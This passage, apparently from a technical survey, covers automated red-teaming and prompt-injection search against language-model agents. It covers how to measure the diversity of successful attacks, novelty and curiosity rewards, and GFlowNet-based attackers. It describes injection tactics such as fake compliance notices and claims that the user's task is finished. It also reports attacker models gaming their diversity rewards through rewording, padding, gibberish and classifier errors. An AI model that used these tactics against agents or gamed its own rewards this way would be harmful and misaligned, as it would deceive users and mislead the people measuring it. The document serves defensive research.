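Entropy is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into the *effective number of types*:

$$S_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}$$

$S_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of equally common types that would give the same entropy. Under the same-repair rule, the six exploits above have shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so $S$ is 3 and $S_{\text{eff}}$ is about 2.7. Under the taxonomy rule, the two types have equal shares, so $S_{\text{eff}}$ is 2. If the full taxonomy listed five types, coverage would be 40 percent and normalised entropy 0.43. If it listed ten, the same results would give 20 percent coverage, so a coverage percentage means little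 without the size of the list.

The effective number is worth tracking because coverage can miss a collapse. On the toy target with ten loopholes, the exploiter's successes start with a normalised entropy of 0.74 and an effective number of 5.5. After training raises the success rate to 99 percent, these fall to 0.36 and 2.3. All ten loopholes still have some chance of turning up, so a long enough run would reach 100 percent coverage both before and after training.

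*Mean pairwise distance* needs no types at all. It averages the distance $d$ between every pair of successful exploits:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

where $d$ is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between two embedding vectors. Since different goals force different wording, it is safer to average only over pairs with the same goal, as Tava did. OpenAI likewise wanted GPT-Red to produce diverse attacks even for the same goal or environment. Damianakis and Psounis instead mask the goal in each text before measuring distance. Even then their two encoders disagreed about whether AutoPI or PIMiner had the more varied successes.

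Distinct counts and taxonomy coverage also grow with the number of successes, so attackers should be compared on equal-sized samples of successes. In full runs against one target model, AutoPI's successes covered 31 of the 34 techniques, PIMiner's covered 22, and those of a third attacker, Climbing the Hill, covered 21. When Damianakis and Psounis compared samples of 98 successes from each, the samples covered an average of 22.9, 20.4 and 16.5 techniques, respectively. AutoPI's lead shrank from nine techniques to two and a half over PIMiner, and from ten to about six over Climbing the Hill.

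### High success with low coverage

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for finding prompt injections in AI agents, reports opposite results for success and coverage. It defines each test by a consequence, such as an unauthorised transfer of money; a method, such as a fake compliance notice; and an environment, the place that holds the planted text, such as a calendar or a file attachment. Each combination with at least one success counts as one unique vulnerability. An attempt succeeds only if the consequence actually occurs and the record of the agent's steps connects it to the planted text.

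Two AI models, which the researchers call experts, propose the tests. The Explore expert looks for consequences and routes that the search has not confirmed, and the Exploit expert repeats and extends what already looks promising. The researchers ran the system with each expert alone and with both.

| Version | Unique vulnerabilities | Success rate per test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit expert only | 24 | 45.5% |
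| Explore expert only | 81 | 40.0% |
| Both experts | 96 | 52.4% |

The exploit-only search has a higher success rate than the explore-only search but finds fewer than a third as many unique vulnerabilities, partly because it could use only the candidates from an initial survey of the agent. He, Mitra and colleagues also don't state how many tests each single-expert version ran. In a full run, each expert proposes up to eight tests in each of eight rounds, so the version with both experts may have run twice as many tests as the others.

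The count of 96 can't be converted into a coverage rate, because nobody knows how many combinations of consequence, method and environment are possible, only that many aren't. The count may also exceed the number of repairs needed. If one fake notice works in a calendar, an inbox and a shared file, ASPIRE records three vulnerabilities that a single change to the agent might close.

The ranking of defences also depends on whether they are compared by success rate or by unique combinations. A filter called PI-Guard lowered ASPIRE's success rate the most, from 52.4 to 42.0 percent on one benchmark and from 37.8 to 29.8 percent on another, and it removed 12.5 percent of the unique combinations. MELON, a defence that re-runs the agent with the user's request masked, removed 18.8 percent of the combinations but left the success rate on the first benchmark almost unchanged at 51.0 percent. Under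 every defence, each of the six injection methods still worked in at least one case.

AutoPI offers a cleaner comparison because two of its strategies had the same budget of 529 attempts per scenario. The strategy that kept refining a strong ready-made attack broke 67.0 percent of the scenarios and covered 20 of the 34 techniques. The one that worked through the whole taxonomy broke 42.9 percent and covered 31.

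These percentages aren't comparable with ASPIRE's, because AutoPI's rate is the share of scenarios that at least one of up to 529 attempts breaks, while ASPIRE's is the share of individual tests that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. Comparing coverage figures likewise requires checking whether they use the same rule for when two exploits count as the same, the same list of exploit types and the same number of attempts.

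Entropy can mislead as well. He, Mitra and colleagues calculate it over unique vulnerabilities, so an attacker that hit one combination a thousand times would score the same as one that hit it once. The result also depends on which part of the combination they measure. The normalised entropy of consequences was 0.90 when a strong model wrote the attacks but 0.59 when a weaker one did, which the researchers call mode collapse. The normalised entropy of methods was about 0.77 for both models, so a team that tracked only methods would have missed the drop.

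### Rewording that passes for variety

Some trainers add reward terms that encourage varied output, but an exploiter can satisfy these terms by varying only the surface of its attacks. The PIPETTE experiments tested two attackers trained with such terms. RL-Hammer's training gives extra reward for injections that share few words or lie far apart in embedding space. PISmith's training adds a bonus for randomness in the choice of each word, which shrinks once the average success in a group passes a threshold. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that their attacker earned the diversity reward by changing letter case and wording or by putting irrelevant text in front, while using the same trick.

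He, Wang and colleagues ran two attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, then trained defenders on the successful injections. Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69 percent of the pairs at least once and supplied 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33 percent and supplied 4,282. But after reinforcement learning, the strongest of three unseen attacks succeeded on 47.5 percent of test pairs against the defender trained on PISmith's injections, and on 27.5 percent against the one trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's data produced the weaker defender in three of four settings. Only the gap between 47.5 and 27.5 percent is large enough to mean much, because the other three differences amount to one or two of the 40 test pairs each.

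To find out whether the attackers had run out of strategies, the researchers needed a measure that ignores wording. A language model read each successful injection and wrote an explanation of how it diverted the agent, leaving out the details of the task. An encoder turned the explanations into vectors, and a technique called *dictionary learning* found a smaller set of basic strategies from which the explanations could be rebuilt. One such strategy is to pretend that the user's task is already finished, and another is to present the attacker's instruction as an item on a to-do list. For an explanation vector $x$ of a new injection, and a matrix $D$ with one column for each basic strategy, the method solves

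$$\min_{\gamma}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - D\gamma\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \gamma\rVert_1$$

The first term rewards weights $\gamma$ that reproduce the explanation closely. The second, with strength $\lambda$, pushes most of the weights to zero, so only a few strategies contribute. Another language model then rates how fully the highest-weighted strategies account for the injection, on a scale that the researchers convert to 0–1. A reworded attack should score near 1, and an attack that uses a new strategy should score near 0.

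He, Wang and colleagues built nine dictionaries for each attacker, 25 training steps apart, each from everything the attacker had found so far. They scored each dictionary on how well it explained ChatInject, a family of attacks that imitate chat transcript formatting and that the attackers had not trained on. The scores should rise if an attacker keeps finding useful strategies. RL-Hammer's scores levelled off at about 0.20 against Qwen3-4B and 0.35 against Llama-8B, and PISmith's stayed flat or slowly fell after the first two dictionaries. PIPETTE's own attacker, whose reward favours successes that the current dictionary explains poorly, later reached about 0.60 and 0.77.

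The downward drift shows a weakness in the measure, because adding attacks to a collection can't reduce the number of strategies in it. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies may crowd out rare ones when the software builds the dictionary. A low score may therefore reflect a poor dictionary, a narrow attacker or both. The test also used only one family of unseen attacks. The flat scores still agree with what RL-Hammer's developers saw when they read their attacks, and the two observations together are stronger evidence than either alone.

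### Signs of collapse during a run

A team running a search can divide it into blocks of, say, 100 attempts and record each block's success rate, the number of new exploit types and the share of the most common type.

New types become rarer in any search of a finite target, so a decline alone is weak evidence of collapse. With its chances held fixed, the toy exploiter finds on average 7.8 of its ten loopholes in the first 100 attempts, 1.2 more in the second 100 and 0.5 more in the third. It finds fewer new loopholes because few are left, and its success rate stays at 47 percent throughout. A fall in new types while the success rate rises is more worrying, because it suggests that the exploiter is getting better at exploits it already knows. AutoPI's strategy of refining one strong attack behaved this way. All 20 of its techniques had appeared by attempt 100 on each scenario, and it found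 no others by attempt 529, but the share of scenarios it broke was still rising slowly at attempt 601. The strategy that worked through the taxonomy had found 24 techniques by attempt 100 and later found seven more.

The share of successes from the most common type separates the two cases more directly. In the toy target, loophole 1 supplies 43 percent of successes while the chances stay fixed, and 79 percent once training has raised the success rate to 99 percent. The share measured in a small block is noisy. With 47 successes and a true share of 43 percent, its standard error is about 7 percentage points, so a 15-point difference between two blocks could easily be chance. A steady rise over several blocks is better evidence of collapse.

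The rule for deciding whether two exploits are the same matters here too. If the rule compares wording, an exploiter that just renames its variables will appear to keep finding new types, and the share of the most common type will stay near zero. Recording the figures under both a fine rule and a coarse one exposes this. If the exploiter produces many new texts but no new root causes, it is rewording the same exploits.

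A search has narrowed partly by chance if restarts with different random choices end in different places, as Tava's three co-trained attackers did. Pooling several runs then widens the search. In the cxxfilt experiment, every run found the same three bugs, each triggered by more than 10,000 crashing inputs, but no run found all nine. Two of the bugs accounted for only 2 and 10 crashing inputs across all runs.

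If every restart finds the same exploit, more restarts will add little. The target may have only a few exploits, or the exploiter may strongly favor one approach. Restarting the same exploiter can't show which explanation is right, but running a different exploiter sometimes can. For example, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen reused a password on the remote login, which Claude and Gemini never tried.

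## Rewarding the exploiter for novelty

The usual objective rewards the thousandth use of a loophole as much as the first. A *novelty bonus* adds reward for output that differs from what the exploiter has already produced, so each loophole earns less the more the exploiter uses it.

### Curiosity in reinforcement learning

The bonus comes from work on agents that learn in settings where rewards are rare, including some video games. An agent that must cross several rooms before it scores a point may never get there by acting at random, and until it does, training has nothing to reinforce. Researchers therefore gave agents a second reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In a 2017 paper on curiosity-driven exploration, Pathak and colleagues rewarded an agent when it poorly predicted the consequences of its actions. Burda and colleagues (2019) trained one neural network to copy the outputs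 of another whose settings were random and fixed. The copy is accurate in situations like those it has trained on and inaccurate elsewhere, so its error measures unfamiliarity. Both bonuses shrink as a situation becomes familiar.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues applied the idea to exploit search in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024). They argued that extra randomness alone would not fix mode collapse, since a random policy can still cycle among a few old attacks. So they stored every attack the exploiter wrote during training and compared each new one with all the earlier ones.

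### The full reward

The exploiter receives a prompt $z$ and writes an attack $x$, and the target replies with $y$. A classifier gives the reply a score $R(y)$ between 0 and 1 for how toxic it is. The training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(y) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \lambda_B B_{\mathrm{BLEU}}(x) + \lambda_C B_{\cos}(x)\right]$$

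The first two terms are success and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The third is an *entropy bonus*. Since $-\log \pi(x \mid z)$ is large for attacks that the exploiter is unlikely to write, it rewards randomness. The last two terms are the novelty bonus:

$$B_{\mathrm{BLEU}}(x) = -\sum_{n} \mathrm{SelfBLEU}_{\mathcal{X}}(x, n) \qquad B_{\cos}(x) = -\sum_{x' \in \mathcal{X}} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big)$$

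$\mathcal{X}$ is the collection of earlier attacks. SelfBLEU measures how many of the *n-grams* (runs of $n$ consecutive words) in $x$ also occur in those attacks. The cosine term uses an encoder $\phi$ to detect attacks that have the same meaning as earlier ones but different wording. Both terms are negative, so the penalty is smaller for attacks that are less similar to those in $\mathcal{X}$.

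Hong and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, $\lambda_E$ to 0.01 and both novelty weights to 1. For targets that follow instructions, they also subtracted another classifier's estimate of the probability that the attack was gibberish.

### One reward calculated for three attacks

The formula for $B_{\cos}$ sums over all earlier attacks, but Hong and colleagues also describe the similarity terms as lying between 0 and 1, like the success score. With 10,000 earlier attacks, a sum could reach the thousands and outweigh the other terms. The calculation below therefore uses average similarities. Its invented inputs describe an exploiter that has spent most of its run on variations of one question.

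| Term | Repeated attack that works | New attack that works | New attack that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Drift penalty (log-ratios 30, 5, 5) | −0.03 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Entropy bonus ($\log \pi$ of −10, −45, −45) | +0.10 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| N-gram overlap | −0.80 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Embedding similarity | −0.90 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Total | −0.73 | 0.945 | 0.095 |

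With only the success score and the drift penalty, the two working attacks would earn 0.87 and 0.895, so training would hardly distinguish them. The other terms, mostly the two similarity terms, widen the gap to about 1.7.

With a novelty reward, a new attack that fails can earn more than a repeated attack that works. This is useful early in a search, because it pushes the exploiter away from a loophole it has already found. If the target has no other loopholes, the same reward trains the exploiter to produce new attacks that fail.

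### What the bonus achieved

Hong and colleagues used a very small exploiter, GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, and trained each method three times. In one task, the exploiter extended the opening words of film reviews to make another GPT-2 model continue with toxic text, and each run produced 100,000 attacks. In two other tasks, it wrote instructions for chat-style models, the larger of which was the 7-billion-parameter Dolly, and each run produced 40,000 attacks.

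On the film reviews, the bonus produced more varied attacks than ordinary reinforcement learning at a similar success rate. On the instruction tasks, it also raised the success rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that successful attacks are harder to find in those tasks, so wider exploration finds more of them. They also tested an earlier method that rewards variety in the target's replies, but its attacks were repetitive, probably because one attack can draw many different replies.

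They then tried ways to get variety on the film reviews that took less compute. A stronger drift penalty made the attacks more varied but less successful, and none of the penalties they tried matched the bonus on both variety and success. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 helped, but much less than the bonus did. The entropy bonus alone raised embedding distance slightly and left n-gram variety unchanged, while the n-gram bonus improved both measures. Combining all three terms gave the most variety. Memory of earlier attacks therefore seems to matter more than randomness, at least for this small exploiter on this task.

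The exploiter found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier called toxic from Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with extensive safety training. Meta had reported no toxic replies from it on a standard test. In several of the published examples, the reply is a confused refusal. One prompt asked about being a doctor, and Llama answered that this wasn't feasible for a language model. The classifier gave that reply a 94 percent probability of being toxic. Some of the 196 prompts probably exploit errors in the classifier, and a novelty bonus rewards the exploiter for finding these just as it does for finding flaws in the target.

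Sixteen people wrote 100 prompts to try to provoke the same model, and none of the prompts worked. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence for automated search. If the exploiter made about 40,000 attempts, as in the other instruction tasks, it succeeded about 0.5 percent of the time. At that rate, 100 attempts would all fail about 61 percent of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence that people are worse at provoking the model.

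### Rewording that earns the bonus

Hong and colleagues' bonus measures how novel the text is, so an exploiter can earn it by rewording an attack, as RL-Hammer's attacker did with its diversity reward. In the logs, the novelty terms stay high while attacks get longer and the number of distinct attack methods stays flat.

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI found another version of the problem. Their attacker asked for a satirical opinion piece on one forbidden subject, then one on another. The attacks' encodings differed because the subjects did, even though the tactic was the same. The researchers therefore separated the choice of goals from the search for tactics.

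A language model first generates the goals, either by inventing them or by extracting them from a collection of human-written attacks. Each goal comes with an instruction, such as to make the target urge the user to exercise, and a yes-or-no question for judging whether the target did so. The attacker also sees a simple example attack for its goal, and its first attempt gets a higher reward for staying close to that example. The examples are varied but mostly don't work, so the attacker learns to make them effective while keeping their variety.

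The attacker then makes a series of attempts at the same goal, five during training. Each time it sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked, and after the first it earns a bonus for differing from them. To make the bonus depend on tactics alone, Beutel and colleagues remove from each attack's vector whatever the goals can account for. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the embeddings of the goals' example attacks, then

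$$\phi_{\mathrm{style}}(p) = \phi(p) - QQ^{\top}\phi(p)$$

The bonus for the latest attack $p_T$ compares it with the most similar earlier one:

$$R_{\mathrm{Div}} = 1 - \max_{t < T}\; \cos\big(\phi_{\mathrm{style}}(p_t),\, \phi_{\mathrm{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

Suppose an attack's embedding has two coordinates, the first describing its goal and the second its tactic. Attacks at (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of −0.28, so an ordinary novelty bonus would treat them as very different. Removing the first coordinate leaves both at (0, 0.6), with a similarity of 1. A real encoder doesn't separate goals from tactics so neatly, so removing the goals also removes any part of a tactic that appears in the example attacks.

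Beutel and colleagues also found that the attacker could raise its diversity reward by padding attacks with arbitrary text, so they penalised length. Their attacker was about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives their results for attacks that try to draw unsafe replies, averaged over ten attempts per goal and three training runs. The two variety columns are calculated from cosine similarities, and higher values mean more varied attacks.

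| Method | Variety of attacks | Variety of tactics | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no further training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Trained on success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity bonus | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Generated goals, single attempts | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Goals and a bonus for differing from earlier attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, with the bonus for tactics only | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

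The last method found more than twice as wide a variety of tactics as the curiosity bonus and had a higher average success rate. The differences among the last three rows are less certain, because results varied a lot between runs. The researchers read the attacks and found that those from the curiosity bonus looked much alike, regardless of their scores on the metrics.

Most attacks also missed their assigned goals. The success rates in the table come from a general moderation classifier. When success was judged by the question for the assigned goal, 15 percent of attacks succeeded with single attempts and 3 percent with the two methods that also rewarded differing from earlier attempts. The attacker had learned to satisfy the moderation classifier, which made up half of its success reward, but not the goal's question, which made up the other half. This didn't happen with prompt injections,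 where the question for each goal was the only test of success. There the tactics-only method succeeded 35 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent without training, and its attacks kept most of their variety.

He, Wang and colleagues replaced text similarity with the strategy dictionary they had used to diagnose mode collapse. *PIPETTE*'s attacker earns a coverage reward

$$r_{\mathrm{cov}} = s \cdot \big(1 - \mathrm{ES}(D, x)\big)$$

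where $s$ is 1 if the injection $x$ works and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mathrm{ES}$ is the grader's score for how well the dictionary $D$ explains it. A working injection with an explanation score of 0.9 earns 0.1, and one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8.

This attacker broke 70.5 percent of its training pairs at least once against Qwen3-4B and 41.1 percent against Llama-8B, more than PISmith or RL-Hammer. Defenders trained on its attacks also resisted attacks better. The table shows how often the strongest of three unseen attacks succeeded against defenders trained by reinforcement learning or by imitating correct behaviour.

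| Defender | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | On PISmith's | On PIPETTE's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

The test set has only 40 pairs, but PIPETTE's attacks gave the best result in every row. He, Wang and colleagues caution that the three sets of attacks also differed in size and sampling, so wider coverage may not fully explain the result. They also have not checked the grader's scores against human judgements, and training an attacker on those scores rewards it for finding the grader's mistakes.

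### A weight that trades away success

The weight on novelty is hard to set even if the bonus recognises loopholes without error. Suppose a success through loophole $i$ earns $1 - \lambda p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of recent attempts that used the loophole and $\lambda$ is the weight, while a failure unlike any earlier attempt earns 0. If the target has $n$ loopholes and the exploiter spreads its attempts evenly over them, each success earns $1 - \lambda/n$, which is more than a novel failure earns if $\lambda < n$. With a larger weight, the exploiter fails more often until successes and novel failures earn the same. Each loophole then accounts for $1/\lambda$ of attempts, and the success rate is $n/\lambda$.

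A weight of 2 would not lower the success rate on the toy target with ten loopholes, where the exploiter would end up using each one 10 percent of the time. On a target with one loophole, the same weight would cut the success rate to 50 percent. The largest weight that preserves the success rate depends on the number of loopholes, which the search is meant to determine.

Even this ideal bonus works slowly at first. With a weight of 1 and the toy exploiter's starting probabilities, the log-odds of loophole 1 over loophole 10 still grow at a rate of 0.07, compared with 0.10 without the bonus. The bonus starts to count against loophole 1 only after loophole 1's share has grown, and by then loophole 10 may have stopped appearing in the samples.

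Experiments on well-defended targets are consistent with this. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the curiosity method's success rate fell drastically against Llama models with safety training, and attributes the drop to the method's fixed weights. The 69 percent in Beutel and colleagues' table comes with a spread between runs of 42 points either way. The curiosity attacker also did well on its first attempt at each goal and worse on later ones. In the logs, the total reward holds steady or rises while the success rate falls, so the two need to be plotted separately. Runs that differ only in their random seed also end with very different results.

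A diversity term can also make training fail completely. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write attacks for any goal described in words. The model trained on 15 goals, such as making a model produce insults, and was tested on six new ones, such as making it write malware. Some runs penalized attacks that resembled a fixed set written by the untrained model.

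When the target in training was Qwen3-8B itself, the penalty slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised it on new ones, and the successful attacks were more varied than the untrained model's. Padmakumar and colleagues also added the penalty to the settings that had worked best without it, which used Gemma 3 12B as the target and three passes through the data instead of one. Training collapsed, and very few attacks succeeded even on the training goals. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference caused the collapse, and the researchers lacked the resources for the runs needed to find out.

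One possible cause is that the researchers gave the diversity term the same weight as the success term. They describe the experiment as rewarding a successful attack with 0.2, but elsewhere they give 1.0 for the same settings. If 0.2 is right, lowering an attack's average similarity to the reference set from 0.6 to 0.3 would add 0.3 to its reward, more than it would earn for succeeding.

Zhao and colleagues remove the fixed weight on success by turning success into a constraint. They argue that a reply scored 0.96 for toxicity is hardly more useful to a tester than one scored 0.83, so pushing the score higher costs variety for little gain. With $N(x)$ for the novelty, entropy and drift terms together, $s$ for the lowest acceptable average success score, and $g$ for the highest acceptable average probability of gibberish, their objective amounts to

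$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda_s,\, \lambda_g \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}[N(x)] + \lambda_s\big(\mathbb{E}[R(y)] - s\big) + \lambda_g\big(g - \mathbb{E}[P_{\mathrm{gib}}(x)]\big)$$

Training raises $\lambda_s$ when the average score is below $s$, so that success counts for more, and lowers it toward zero when the average is above $s$, so that the exploiter can concentrate on variety. On the one-loophole target with a novelty weight of 2, a threshold of 0.8 would push $\lambda_s$ up to 1.6 and hold success at 80 percent. Zhao and colleagues report more varied attacks than the curiosity method produces at several levels of success, and safer models after training on the attacks. However, the threshold applies to the average, so an exploiter could meet a threshold of 0.5 with half its attacks scoring 1 and the rest scoring 0. If the target made the threshold unreachable, $\lambda_s$ would rise without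 limit and the exploiter would again pursue success alone.

Beutel and colleagues multiply their reward terms instead of adding them. With a similarity of 0.9 for the repeated attack in the earlier calculation and 0.3 for the new ones, the repeated success would earn $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, the new success $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$ and the new failure $0.05 \times 0.7 = 0.035$, so the new failure no longer outscores the repeated success. But a product close to zero provides little signal for training, so they keep the length term between 0.5 and 1.

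*PIPETTE* gives its coverage reward only to injections that work. The large reward gap between failure and success can then outweigh small differences in novelty. Take a group of four attempts, in which two succeed with coverage rewards of 0.1 and 0.3 and two fail. If training adds the success and coverage rewards and then rescales the sum across the group, the successes get weights of about 0.8 and 1.2. He, Wang and colleagues rescale each reward separately before adding. With equal weighting, the successes then get 1.0 and 2.6, which favors the more novel one much more strongly.

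Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty weights need tuning, and suggest using EIPO, an algorithm that puts the main reward ahead of secondary ones such as novelty. They did not test it for this purpose.

### Gibberish

Random characters are unlike anything the exploiter has written before, so they score well on every measure of text novelty. The entropy bonus also encourages gibberish, because it rewards choosing all words with equal probability. The penalty for drifting from the starting model should prevent this, but at Hong and colleagues' setting it is only 0.03 for the repeated attack in the example. In the logs, gibberish appears as attacks to which the starting model assigns very low probability, usually with a falling success rate.

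Hong and colleagues' gibberish classifier dealt with the obvious cases, and they report that every method satisfied it easily. Their exploiter still found a similar trick, writing unfinished sentences, because Dolly tended to complete them rather than follow them as instructions. Zhao and colleagues use a gibberish classifier as a constraint, and *PIPETTE*'s coverage reward is zero for broken text that doesn't work.

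Whether to exclude gibberish that works as an exploit depends on the target. Someone testing a chatbot may care only about messages that real users would send. When the target is an automatic test or a reward function, gibberish that passes is an exploit like any other, and penalizing gibberish would hide it.

### Strategies that count as new again

Hong and colleagues base the embedding bonus on an attack's average similarity to everything the exploiter has written, so each past attack counts for very little once the history is long. Suppose the exploiter has written 10,000 attacks and finds an unusual one whose average similarity to them is 0.2. After 100 exact repetitions, that average has risen only to about 0.21, so the attack still earns nearly its full bonus. Zhao and colleagues observed exploiters repeating such outliers, so they compare each attack with only its $k$ nearest neighbours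 in the history. With $k = 10$, ten repetitions bring the similarity to 1. Someone who can't change the bonus can still log both numbers, because a low average similarity with a nearest-neighbour similarity close to 1 means the exploiter is repeating an outlier.

Forgetting causes the opposite problem. If *PIPETTE* built its dictionary only from recent attacks, an old strategy would drop out and earn full reward when the attacker returned to it. The attacker could then rotate among a few strategies indefinitely. The logs would show each strategy's share falling and rising and a steady flow of apparent discoveries, but the total number of types found since the start would not grow. A dictionary that never changed would also fail, since the attacker could find one strategy missing from it and repeat that.

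He, Wang and colleagues rebuild the dictionary at regular intervals, keeping the old records and adding only new ones that the current dictionary explains poorly. This filter stops thousands of copies of a common strategy from crowding out rare strategies.

All five methods leave some way for an old strategy to earn the bonus again:

| Method | What it compares a new attack with | How an old strategy can still earn the bonus |
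|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | All earlier attacks, on average | By being an outlier in a long history |
| Zhao and colleagues | The nearest earlier attacks | By changing its wording enough to move away from them |
| Beutel and colleagues | Earlier attempts in the same series | By waiting for the next series, which starts with no memory |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | A fixed set from the untrained model | By staying far from that set, however often it repeats |
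| He, Wang and colleagues | A dictionary of strategies | By repeating a new strategy until the next rebuild |

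## Training the exploiter to sample loopholes in proportion to reward

A novelty bonus is a second reward, added to offset the side effects of training the exploiter to maximize the first. Another approach replaces the goal of maximizing reward and trains the exploiter to write each text with probability proportional to its reward, so that it keeps using every loophole that earns reward and uses two equally good ones equally often.

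*Generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, are models trained to sample outputs in proportion to their reward. An early use was designing molecules that might bind to a protein, where the estimated binding strength has many separate peaks and researchers want candidates from all of them.

### The trajectory-balance objective

Let $R(x)$ be the reward for a text $x$, which must be above zero, if only slightly, for every text. Adding up the rewards of all possible texts gives the *normalising constant*

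$$Z = \sum_x R(x)$$

and the goal is $\pi(x) = R(x)/Z$. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The "flow" in the name comes from a comparison with water in pipes. An amount $Z$ enters at the empty text and divides at every choice of token, and the amount that reaches each finished text equals its reward.

There are far too many texts to compute $Z$ directly. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, therefore train an estimate $Z_\theta$ along with the policy. For text, their objective is to minimise

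$$\mathcal{L}(x;\theta) = \left(\log \frac{Z_\theta\, \pi_\theta(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2$$

The loss is zero when $Z_\theta\,\pi_\theta(x)$ equals $R(x)$, as it does when the policy samples texts in proportion to reward. The loss for text doesn't require the extra term used for molecules, because a text's tokens are generated in only one order, while the same molecule can be built in several.

Suppose a target has three loopholes with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, each exploited by only one text, and all other texts get almost no reward. Then $Z$ is about 2.4, and the shares proportional to reward are 41.7, 37.5 and 20.8 percent. Suppose also that the exploiter uses the first loophole on 80 percent of attempts, the second on 15 percent and the third on 5 percent. For the first loophole, $2.4 \times 0.8 = 1.92$, which is more than its reward of 1.0, so training makes it less likely even though it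 always works. For the third, $2.4 \times 0.05 = 0.12$, which is less than its reward of 0.5, so training makes it more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning would make the first loophole even more likely, because its reward is above the average of 0.96.

### How the temperature splits three loopholes

Trainers usually raise the reward to the power $1/\beta$ first, where $\beta$ is a *temperature*. The middle columns of the table below show each loophole's share of the successes. The last column assumes that 1,000 other texts fail but still receive a reward of 0.01 each from an imperfect classifier.

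| Temperature $\beta$ | Loophole paying 1.0 | Paying 0.9 | Paying 0.5 | Attempts that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.2% | 33.9% | 31.9% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 41.7% | 37.5% | 20.8% | 80.6% |
| 0.5 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 12.1% | 4.6% |
| 0.1 | 74.1% | 25.8% | 0.07% | almost none |
| 0.02 | 99.5% | 0.5% | almost none | almost none |

At a high temperature, the exploiter samples the loopholes almost equally but nearly every attempt fails, while a low temperature brings back the mode collapse that the method should prevent. A temperature of 0.5 is a good compromise in this example, but the best value depends on the number of failing texts and their rewards, which nobody knows for a real target.

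### Flow training followed by imitation

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, brought GFlowNets to exploit search. Their reward is

$$R(x) = s(x)^{1/\beta}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

where $s(x)$ is the classifier's score for the target's replies, averaged on a logarithmic scale over five replies, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The second factor keeps the attacks readable, and $\gamma$ is its temperature. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the goal is the same distribution as the optimum under a drift penalty, if the reward there is $\log s(x)$. So the method differs from penalised reinforcement learning mainly in how it reaches that distribution.

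The trajectory-balance loss works on any text, even text the current policy would rarely write. Lee and colleagues could therefore store past attacks and train on them again, drawing about half of each batch from the store. This way, a rare success can keep influencing training after the policy has stopped producing it, whereas the usual reinforcement-learning update uses only fresh attempts. They also varied the sampling temperature of new attacks between 0.5 and 2.0.

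The attacker was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, first fine-tuned on 3,003 harmful prompts from two public collections. Flow training alone worked well against GPT-2 and Dolly. Its success rate dropped sharply against targets with safety training, where few attacks succeed.

Lee and colleagues also found it hard to balance the two temperatures. In one example, three prompts all scored above 0.9 for toxicity, but their log-likelihoods under the starting model were about −26 for the shortest and −83 and −88 for the longer two. With the paper's settings, the short prompt should appear roughly $10^{25}$ times as often as the one at −83. Lowering $\beta$ gives the toxicity score more weight, but it also draws the attacker toward strange texts that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic.

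Their second stage avoids this balancing. They collected every attack from the first stage that scored above 0.7 for toxicity and had a log-likelihood above −100. They then went back to the fine-tuned GPT-2 and trained it by *maximum likelihood*, which means raising the probability of the collected texts. Every collected text counts equally, so the huge differences in reward no longer matter. The second stage took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first.

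The table shows how attackers trained against Gemma 2B, a small Google model, performed on two models they had not trained against. The first row is a standard reinforcement-learning method with no reward for variety.

| Method | Success on Gemma 2B | On Llama 2 7B | On Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Curiosity bonus | 0% | 0% | 0% |
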